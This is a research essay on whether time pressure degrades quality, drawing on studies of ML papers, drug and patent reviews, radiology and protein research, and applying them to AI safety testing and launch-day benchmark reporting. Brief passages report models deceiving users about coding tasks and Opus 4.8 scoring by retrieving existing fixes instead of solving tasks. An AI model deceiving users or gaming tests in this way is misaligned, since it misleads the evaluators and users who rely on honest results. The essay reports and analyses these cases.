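Bianchi and colleagues blamed the field's pace, including competitive deadlines, for some of these mistakes, but did not test this. Their comparison of publications is still useful because TMLR has no submission deadlines.

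| Publication | Submission deadline | Papers checked | Mistakes per paper, all years | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a possibly serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | yes | 1,600 (2018–2025) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 24% |
| NeurIPS | yes | 500 (2021–2025) | 4.7 | 5.9 | 31% |
| TMLR | no | 400 (2022–2025) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 36% |

TMLR, the journal without deadlines, has the most mistakes per paper over all years, but this comparison is unfair to it because mistakes became more common over time and the ICLR sample starts in 2018, four years before TMLR began. In 2025 alone, TMLR falls between the two conferences. Even that order may be due to chance, because TMLR and NeurIPS differ by only 0.4 mistakes per paper, and the sample includes only about 100 papers from each that year. Judging from the figures, individual papers typically differ from the average by about 2 mistakes.

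Differences in length also complicate the comparison, since a longer paper has more room for mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues controlled for length only at NeurIPS, by checking the first ten pages of each paper. Authors also choose where to publish. Some TMLR papers may have been written in a hurry for a conference and rejected there, and a paper with many proofs may suit a journal better than a conference. So the comparison cannot rule out some harm from deadlines. But TMLR has no submission deadlines and does not look clearly better than the conferences, which suggests that deadlines are not the main source of mistakes.

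The rise in mistakes over time is also weak evidence that deadlines make papers worse. NeurIPS papers averaged 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Part of this increase may be because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main file during this period, which gave the checker more text to process, but mistakes also increased in the first ten pages. NeurIPS had a deadline in both years, so having one cannot explain the change. The average at TMLR, which has no deadline, also rose, from 5.0 to 5.5.

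Growth in the number of papers is a more plausible cause. Submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. *Position* (2025), a critique of large AI conferences, reports that the average AI author's output doubled in ten years to more than 4.5 papers a year. Someone who writes twice as many papers has less time for each, which is a form of time pressure. Frequent deadlines may encourage this by giving researchers more chances to submit, but so may hiring committees that count papers.

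### Attempts to reproduce results

Another way to judge a paper is to rebuild its method and see whether it works. Over eight years, the computer scientist Edward Raff tried to implement the algorithms in 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%. A follow-up paper, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021), estimated how long 90 of the successful attempts had taken. Half took less than about two months, but some took years.

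In Raff's attempts to reproduce machine learning papers, the year of publication made no detectable difference to whether a paper could be reproduced. If the field's faster pace had steadily made papers worse, newer ones should have failed more often. But Raff finished by 2019, before much of the field's recent growth. Clearly written papers took far less time to reproduce, and papers that gave their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) had a different success rate from those that did not. A hurried author could easily neglect to write clearly and to list hyperparameters, though Raff did not measure haste.

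These attempts therefore do not isolate the effect of deadlines. One person made them all, so a failure may reflect that person's skills or patience as well as a paper's faults. The follow-up also dropped the place of publication from its analysis because some categories had become too small, so it cannot compare conferences with journals.

Raff also cites Dacrema and colleagues, who tried to reproduce 18 recommendation algorithms based on neural networks. They could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort, and properly tuned older methods beat 6 of those 7. Tuning a rival method takes time and can only make one's own results look less impressive, so it is an obvious step to skip before a deadline. But authors who want their paper accepted have an incentive to skip it even without a deadline.

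### Fabricated citations

Fabricated citations are a clear sign that nobody checked a paper. Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles, and an author who looked one up would usually discover this within a minute. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and confirmed at least 100 fabricated citations (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Their company sells the detection tool they used, so it benefits from the publicity, but anyone can verify that a reference does not exist.

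The citations appeared in about 1% of the papers. Fortune (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers, and The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The company had already found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that reviewers had given some of those papers 8 out of 10.

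Conferences on language processing have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper published at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated citation. Most of these papers were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025.

The spread of AI writing tools can explain this sudden increase, but deadlines cannot, because conferences had them long before language models could write references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. These were especially common in papers whose style suggested AI assistance and in those by small teams of early-career authors. The papers came from arXiv, two other preprint sites and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical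 articles. Researchers can post or submit most such work on any day of the year.

Haste may still explain why authors failed to check what a model had written. Someone rushing to finish a paper is more likely to ask a chatbot for references and paste in the answer. A fair test would compare early and late submissions to the same conference, or conference papers with TMLR papers that used AI to a similar extent. None of these audits made either comparison, and they don't rule out weak reviewing as another explanation.

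### Models built in an emergency

The COVID-19 pandemic created intense time pressure without a conference deadline. In 2020, researchers around the world hurried to build models that could diagnose the disease, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) searched for papers from roughly the first nine months of that year and found 2,212. They kept 415 after an initial screening, and only 62 of those passed a quality check. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

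Some of the faults were basic. Several teams trained models on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and, for comparison, a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model can get an excellent score on such data by learning to tell adults from children, even if it can't recognise the disease. Other teams used public collections that combined older ones and could contain the same image more than once. If one copy ends up in the training data and another in the test data, the model is tested on an image it was trained on, which can inflate its score.

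More time would probably have exposed some of these faults, since a doctor who looked at the images could have spotted the children. But good data were also scarce early in the pandemic, and teams without medical expertise used whatever was public. Reviewers and editors were under pressure to publish quickly too. Roberts and colleagues documented a large amount of poor, hurried work, but they had no comparison group of similar models built at an ordinary pace, so their review does not show how much of the poor quality was due to haste.

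### An experiment that could settle the question

Conferences could measure the effect of deadlines, because they already run experiments on their own procedures. NeurIPS sent a random sample of papers to a second committee in 2014 and 2021, and ICLR 2025 gave randomly chosen reviewers feedback from a language model. None of these experiments changed how much time authors had.

A conference could give a random group of authors two extra weeks and then count the mistakes in both groups' papers. If the number of mistakes varies as much as it did in the papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked, about 250 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a mistake per paper. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, so counting the mistakes would be cheap.

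The main obstacle is fairness, because authors with the earlier deadline would have good reason to complain. The result would also need careful interpretation, because some authors would use the extra two weeks to start another paper instead of checking the first. Finding that they did this would be informative, since Bengio's argument depends on researchers using extra time to improve their papers.

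## What do studies that isolate the effect of haste show?

Most of the studies that come closest to isolating the effect of haste found that it lowers quality, though one of the best-known results is in dispute. Researchers outside AI have found settings where people had more or less time for reasons largely unrelated to the case they were working on. Biologists hurry when they fear that a rival will publish first, US drug reviewers work to legal deadlines, and patent examiners get fewer hours per application after each promotion. In one experiment, researchers had radiologists read scans faster. Nobody has found a comparable setting in AI safety testing.

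Only the radiology experiment set people's pace directly. The other studies reduce confounding but don't remove it, so their reliability depends heavily on how each one chose its comparison group.

### Races to solve protein structures

The best evidence about producing research comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories upload the structures they solve. To solve a structure, a scientist grows a crystal of a protein, fires X-rays at it, and fits a model of its atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive scores every structure on the same scales, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on reviewers' opinions or citations.

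They combined three scores into one index. The first is resolution, the smallest distance visible in the data. Below 1.5 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre), scientists can place atoms with almost no errors, and above 4 the positions of atoms are meaningless. The second tests the finished model against about 10% of the data, which the scientist set aside beforehand. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63. The third is the share of the protein chain that bends at implausible angles.

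In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the same researchers found that structural biology teams who lost a race to publish received 21% fewer citations, which gives biologists good reason to hurry. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein estimated each protein's "potential" by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They used only facts known before anyone had solved the structure, including the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

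Their sample contained 20,434 proteins whose structure nobody had solved before. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among ordinary university and company laboratories, teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to solve a high-potential protein. The laboratories finished these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

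Larger proteins are usually harder to solve, but adjusting for size reduced the drop in quality for important proteins by only 10%. The same scientists also did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their other ones, so the drop is not just a result of careless scientists preferring famous proteins. Important proteins may still be harder to solve in ways that the archive does not record.

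Hill and Stein therefore looked for scientists who work on similar proteins but have less reason to race. They chose structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less to gain from being first. If important proteins are just harder to study, the quality of these groups' work should fall on those proteins by as much as other laboratories' does.

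| | Change in time, low- to high-potential protein | Change in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | −0.26 |
| Other laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | −0.65 |
| Difference | 4.3 months shorter | −0.39 |

Both groups produced lower-quality work on more important proteins, but the drop was much larger where scientists were racing. The structural genomics groups' drop of 0.26 standard deviations may reflect unmeasured difficulty, since they also spent longer on important proteins. Subtracting it from the racing scientists' drop leaves about 0.4 standard deviations as the effect of competition. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, because the structural genomics groups probably feel some competition too.

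The subtraction works only if hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups, and the groups differ in other ways. Structural genomics groups solved smaller and simpler proteins and listed more people per structure (8.1 on average, against 4.6). Human proteins provide a separate check. They attract more races, probably because of their medical uses, and were if anything slightly less complex than other proteins in the sample. Laboratories solved them about two months faster than the others, and at 0.2 standard deviations lower quality.

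A short recorded time doesn't necessarily mean that a project was rushed, so it would be wrong to conclude that losing four months lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The archive records only the time between the X-ray experiment and the upload. This includes writing the paper but leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest and strongly affects quality. Structural genomics groups seldom wrote a paper and finished more than a year sooner on average, yet their work was as good or better.

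Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they described an imaginary project to scientists in several fields and randomly varied how much competition the scientists would expect. Those who expected strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The scientists were only saying what they would do, but because the level of competition was assigned at random, differences in project difficulty cannot explain the result.

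About 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of the resolution that scientists generally need to design a drug. Later teams recover most of the quality lost to haste, but they nearly always need a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

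Reviewing someone else's work is closer to what a safety tester does. In 1992, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs, in return for fees from drug companies. Reviewers had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months (later cut to ten) for standard ones. They had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, or the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars. Once a deadline passed, they had much less reason to hurry.

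In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed their data, and the three published a correction. Carpenter then returned to the question with new co-authors and data from a longer period. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012) first examined when the FDA had approved each of 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008.

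Approvals bunched before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals moved with it. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadlines.

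The evidence on safety is weaker. In a sample of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high in the pre-deadline group. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, this ratio would imply that about 12% of the pre-deadline drugs were. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high.

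Both estimates are very imprecise because these events are rare. The published standard errors imply a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings. The FDA and drug companies also issued about 70% more safety alerts per drug for the pre-deadline group. The difference in how often companies stopped selling particular dosages was not statistically significant.

The main objection is that reviewers don't approve drugs at random points in the schedule. If they approve straightforward drugs early and spend longer on doubtful ones, drugs approved near the deadline will cause more problems later, even if nobody rushes. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing drugs with similar recorded features, but acknowledged that other differences could remain.

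Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the result in *Time Enough for Safety*, reporting several clear errors in the data and saying that Carpenter and colleagues had omitted obvious confounding factors. When they corrected the errors and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was not a neutral party, having been among the FDA officials who disputed the 2008 paper, but the earlier correction makes the complaint about data errors harder to dismiss. Because withdrawals are rare, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result considerably. The deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but whether they made those drugs less safe remains unsettled.

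If deadlines did make FDA drug reviews worse, the damage may have occurred in the last steps of the review, an explanation that Carpenter and colleagues considered plausible but did not test. Reviewers usually settle the wording of the label at the end, and in a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing this step. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. A reviewer could therefore be right to approve a drug but fail to warn doctors properly about its risks.

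Drug regulators also rush to meet informal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of them, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

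The calendar allows a better comparison than the legal deadlines, because the timing of a national holiday is unrelated to how dangerous a drug is. Cohen and colleagues interpret the surges as "desk-clearing", in which reviewers hurry to finish files before a break. But reviewers can choose which files to finish, so the drugs they approve in December may differ from those they leave until January.

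The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, which gives developers of some promising drugs more contact with senior regulators, shortened late-stage clinical development by 24% with no detectable difference in the safety of the approved drugs. But the programme may have saved time by simplifying trials and settling questions sooner, so the result may not show what happens when people have less time for the same work.

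### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner searches earlier inventions and publications to decide whether the invention in an application is new and not obvious. The US patent office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must find grounds to reject it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, two legal scholars who have studied the effects of limiting examiners' time.

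In written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman explained that each promotion reduces the time an examiner gets for an application by roughly 10% to 15%, or two or three hours on a 19-hour review. Examiners at the top level get about half as long as those at the bottom.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents appeared to be of below-average quality. Because the researchers compared examiners with their own earlier records, a tendency to promote lenient examiners cannot by itself explain the result.

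Promoted examiners have also spent longer in the job, and that experience could explain why they grant more patents. Written Description (2014), a blog about patent research, notes that Lemley and Sampat had already found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Experience alone should raise the grant rate gradually between promotions, whereas having less time per application should make it jump when a promotion takes effect.

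Frakes and Wasserman therefore divided examiners at each level into groups by years of experience. But they cautioned that separating the two effects is very difficult, especially at the lower levels, where examiners often stay only briefly. Promotion may also bring less supervision, which could have a similar effect.

Cutting examiners' hours may not increase time pressure proportionally, because an experienced examiner probably needs less time for the same application. Part of the cut may therefore do no harm. A higher grant rate is also not necessarily worse, because junior examiners might reject too many good applications. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that promoted examiners grant invalid patents, but they assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

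### Radiologists told to read faster

Sokolovskaya and colleagues avoided most of these problems by controlling the pace themselves. They sorted 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis into four levels of complexity, then randomly assigned each of five radiologists 12 scans to report at normal speed and another 12 to report faster (*Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting*, Radiology Monthly, 2015).

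The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points if each report is treated as independent. Because only five radiologists took part, the effect on radiologists in general is even less certain.

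Sokolovskaya, interviewed in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), wanted a larger study at several hospitals, with scans more like those in an average workload. Muroff and Berlin argued more broadly that studies of a few radiologists and a limited number of scans cannot support conclusions about the whole profession, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* Radiologists who choose to work quickly may also differ from those a researcher has told to speed up.

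Ivanovic and colleagues studied ordinary hospital records of brain and nervous system scans from 2014 to 2020 and found that errors were linked to busier shifts, weekend work and longer reading times, as Medical Xpress (2023) reports. Hard scans probably take longer to read and are also easier to get wrong, so the link with reading time does not mean that reading slowly causes mistakes, and it need not contradict the experiment.

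In a smaller comparison reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT scans with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes to read, almost the same as the 25.0 minutes for comparison scans. The study covered only 27 CT examinations, and differences in difficulty could again have hidden an effect of speed.

### Missed problems and hard cases

Haste mostly increases the number of missed problems. Hurried radiologists overlooked more abnormalities, hurried software testers found fewer faults, and patent examiners with fewer hours searched less for reasons to reject applications. If the disputed drug results are right, some of the risks that appeared after approval should have been on the label from the start. A reviewer who finds no problem lets the work through, so less searching leads to more wrongly cleared scans, granted patents and approved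 drugs.

*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* supports this distinction. It compares errors in which radiologists missed something on a scan of the brain or nervous system with errors in which they noticed it but misjudged what it meant. Radiologists had been reading an average of 6.01 cases an hour when they missed something, compared with 5.03 when they misjudged what they saw. Misses also tended to happen later in a shift than misjudgments. Because the comparison includes only scans that were read incorrectly, it shows which kind of error is associated with speed but not whether speed produces more errors overall.

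Carpenter and colleagues included only approved drugs, so they could not have found a good drug that a hurried reviewer wrongly refused. Frakes and Wasserman's evidence is more informative on this point because they could observe both grants and rejections. If haste simply led examiners to make more errors of both kinds, there would be no obvious reason for grants to rise.

These studies do not establish that haste does the most harm in hard cases. The radiologists made only 22 major misses, too few to compare four levels of complexity reliably. In the drug data, the association between deadlines and safety problems was about the same for priority and standard drugs, although one might expect novel drugs to be harder for reviewers to judge.

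Hill and Stein found that quality suffered mainly on high-potential proteins, the ones other scientists most wanted to use. On low-potential proteins, ordinary laboratories did work of much the same quality as structural genomics groups, and a gap appeared only as potential rose. This pattern follows competition rather than difficulty, since adjusting for protein size barely changed it.

### What carries over to AI testing

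These studies make it more likely that haste lowers the quality of AI safety testing, but they can't tell us by how much, because a radiologist reads a scan in minutes, while an alignment audit involves many different tasks and has no agreed list of abnormalities to find. The direction of the errors is more likely to be the same in safety testing as in these studies. If a company plans to release a model unless testers find a serious problem, every search the testers skip makes release more likely, just as every search a patent examiner skips makes a grant more likely.

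Drug reviewers judge evidence that a company has already gathered, whereas AI evaluators usually have to create it by designing tasks, running the model and examining what it did. If a drug reviewer loses a month, a colleague can return to the clinical trial results later, but an AI evaluator who loses a month may never run some of the tests. In this respect evaluators are more like the structural biologists, whose hurried experiments other teams had to repeat from the beginning. The drug studies may therefore underestimate the harm done by a short testing window.

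Drug reviewers also have more power than most AI evaluators, because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while most evaluators cannot block a release. Haste may lead a drug reviewer to make the wrong decision, but an AI evaluator who hurries gives incomplete information to the company that decides. The harm from a rushed evaluation therefore depends partly on how the company interprets the report. If the evaluators ran half of their planned tests and found no problems, managers might treat the result as reassuring or delay the release until the remaining tests are finished.

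FDA reviewers have incentives closer to those of a company's own safety staff. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Like the developers in Austin's model, safety staff who can delay a launch must choose between a visible delay and a hidden shortcut. External evaluators who cannot delay a release do not face this choice, though they may still hurry to finish before their findings become irrelevant.

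Competition could also lead AI companies to rush most on the models that most need testing. Structural biologists rushed their work on the most important proteins because their rivals wanted them too. If AI companies likewise rush their most capable models, they may be rushing the ones with the most dangerous abilities. This is an inference from another field, but it is one reason to consider minimum testing periods that apply equally to all competitors.

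Late corrections would probably help less in AI than they did in structural biology. Other laboratories eventually replaced most of the poor protein structures, which meant much of the lasting cost was financial. If evaluators find a dangerous ability a month after a model's release, people may already have used it to do harm. A company that has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies.

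## What goes wrong when benchmark results are prepared for a launch?

Companies have launched AI models with mislabelled charts, scores that changed within hours, and comparisons between tests run under different conditions. In the clearest case of deadline pressure, OpenAI's chief executive blamed the errors on tired staff and a last-minute rush. Other errors have no stated cause or come from faults in the benchmark itself. Some results mislead because a company chose its most flattering figure, which more time would not prevent. Even a correct score is less precise than it looks, and a team in a hurry has fewer chances to measure the uncertainty.

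### From a finished model to a published score

A launch team first picks a checkpoint, the benchmarks, and settings such as how long the model may reason. It then runs the benchmarks, grades the answers, repeats the runs, collects competitors' scores, and draws the charts. Rushing could cause problems at every step, though for most steps this is an inference.

Settings can change a score considerably. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that switching the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on another benchmark depending on which programming interface connected the harness to its model. A team that has a day rather than a week may not have time to try several configurations, so it may reuse the last model's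 settings and underestimate the new one.

Servers that time out or cut answers short can also lower a score. Epoch AI tested open models through different hosting companies and found that the companies served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. Hosting companies usually fix such bugs over time, but independent evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible, so evaluators are the most likely to encounter the bugs.

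Grading faults may go unnoticed unless someone reads the failed attempts. A rival's score copied from a leaderboard may come from a different harness than the lab's own. Someone may also put the wrong numbers on the slides.

### The GPT-5 charts

OpenAI's livestream presenting GPT-5 in August 2025 included at least two faulty charts. One showed how often the model deceived users about coding tasks. According to PC Gamer, the corrected rate was 16.5%, which matched the height of the original bar, so the printed number was wrong. The other chart showed results on SWE-bench Verified and had a bar of the wrong height.

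Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people "were working late and were very tired" and that a lot comes together for a livestream "in the last hours", VentureBeat reports. This is the most direct evidence that haste caused a launch-day error, but it is brief and comes from someone with an interest in a harmless explanation. Altman also mentions both tiredness and lack of time, and either can cause mistakes on its own. These mistakes were easy to spot because the bars didn't match the numbers. If someone had typed a wrong score and the software had drawn the bar from it, viewers would have seen no mismatch.

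The corrected SWE-bench chart put GPT-5 at 74.9%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, at 74.5%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used only 477 of the 500 tasks, and some observers wondered whether it had left out tasks that would have lowered GPT-5's score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had also run 477 tasks for its earlier models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems, so it probably did not choose the subset to beat Opus 4.1.

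The 23 missing tasks could still change the ranking. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the other 477, so its score on all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed every missing task and 76.1% if it solved them all. It would need to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead.

### Scores that changed on launch day

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a weaker case, because the company did not blame haste. OpenAI published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon. The company did not disclose why it withdrew the announcement, but said the reason was unrelated to the scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed.

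| Result | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, grew from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank to 14.6. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so the lead changed only because Fable 5.1's score did. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later considered reversing this change because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy.

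OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch.

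The hallucination rate halved and then returned to its old value by the next day, which suggests that OpenAI published before it had finished checking. Nobody outside the company knows whether another week would have helped. Not all of the changes favoured OpenAI. For example, it raised Fable 5.1's score on a healthcare test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

### Corrections after publication

After launching Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic replaced a chart comparing cost and performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach, a software developer, reported that Anthropic had explained the change in its changelog, saying that the original chart used a simpler method than the company's standard one and underestimated the model. Schmalbach accepted that the new chart might be more accurate but wanted Anthropic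 to publish both versions with their data. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why it had used the simpler method.

In this case, Anthropic corrected a chart that had made its model look worse. If confirmation bias leads hurried teams to recheck only disappointing scores, the errors they miss will tend to make their models look better.

System cards also contain small errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it the next day. It fixed two model names, removed a quotation that came from a different model, and updated its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

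Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a section on teams of agents. Six days later, Anthropic corrected this to no limit. This affects how readers should interpret the test, because a model with no limit can keep working for longer. Anthropic also corrected one score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from 70.7% to 70.6%. That card says staff used the model to fix its own evaluation code under time pressure, but it does not connect this to the wrong score.

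These changelogs are weak evidence about haste, because they rarely give causes and long documents contain mistakes even when nobody hurries. They also include only the errors that someone noticed and the developer chose to list, so a developer that publishes no changelog may have made more mistakes.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some wrong scores come from faults that were in a benchmark long before the launch. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The team that runs it describes a large correction in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team first published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with the team's harness. Switching to Claude Code raised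 the score to 78%.

Carlini had also found faults in the grading. The team spent three days checking the results, marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct, and removed a ninth task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%. The grader had seemed adequate when the best agents scored about 20%, but Opus 4.5 often solved tasks correctly in ways the benchmark's designers had not expected.

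The team did not blame haste. It had used one standard harness to compare models fairly, and the older Opus 4.1 had scored almost 10 points higher with that harness than with Claude Code. Extra time before publication would have helped only if someone had used it to try another harness or read the failed attempts.

Other popular benchmarks have had similar faults. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in its test of command-line work. One task's instructions had specified code in one database language, but its tests checked for another. After the fixes, the score of Opus 4.6 with Claude Code rose by 12.1%. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on one mathematics benchmark to 42% on another.

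OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had encouraged developers to use in place of SWE-bench Verified. The audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. A launch team that reports dozens of benchmarks could not audit them all this way in its final week.

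Broken tasks can also inflate a score. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were so lax that incomplete solutions passed. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to these fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also makes a competing model, but that model's score fell even further.

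### Choosing which result to publish

Selective reporting differs from error because the published number can be accurate and still mislead. In 2025, Meta submitted one version of its Llama 4 model to LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and released a different version to the public. More time before the launch would not have removed this difference. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" the results.

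The dispute over o3 is less clear. When OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024, it announced a score above 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI curates. By January the result had become what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The tests probably differed in model version, computing power and problem set. Nobody has shown that haste played a part.

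The choice of harness made an even larger difference for Astra. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested the model with two harnesses and published both results. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with one from OpenAI that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness when reasoning was turned off.

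Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin admits that her own publication did the same. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

Extra time can make selective reporting worse by allowing more test runs. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A company that publishes the best of 5 runs will report 71.7% on average, and one that publishes the best of 20 will report 72.8%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe". A company can avoid this bias by deciding in advance to publish the average of all its runs.

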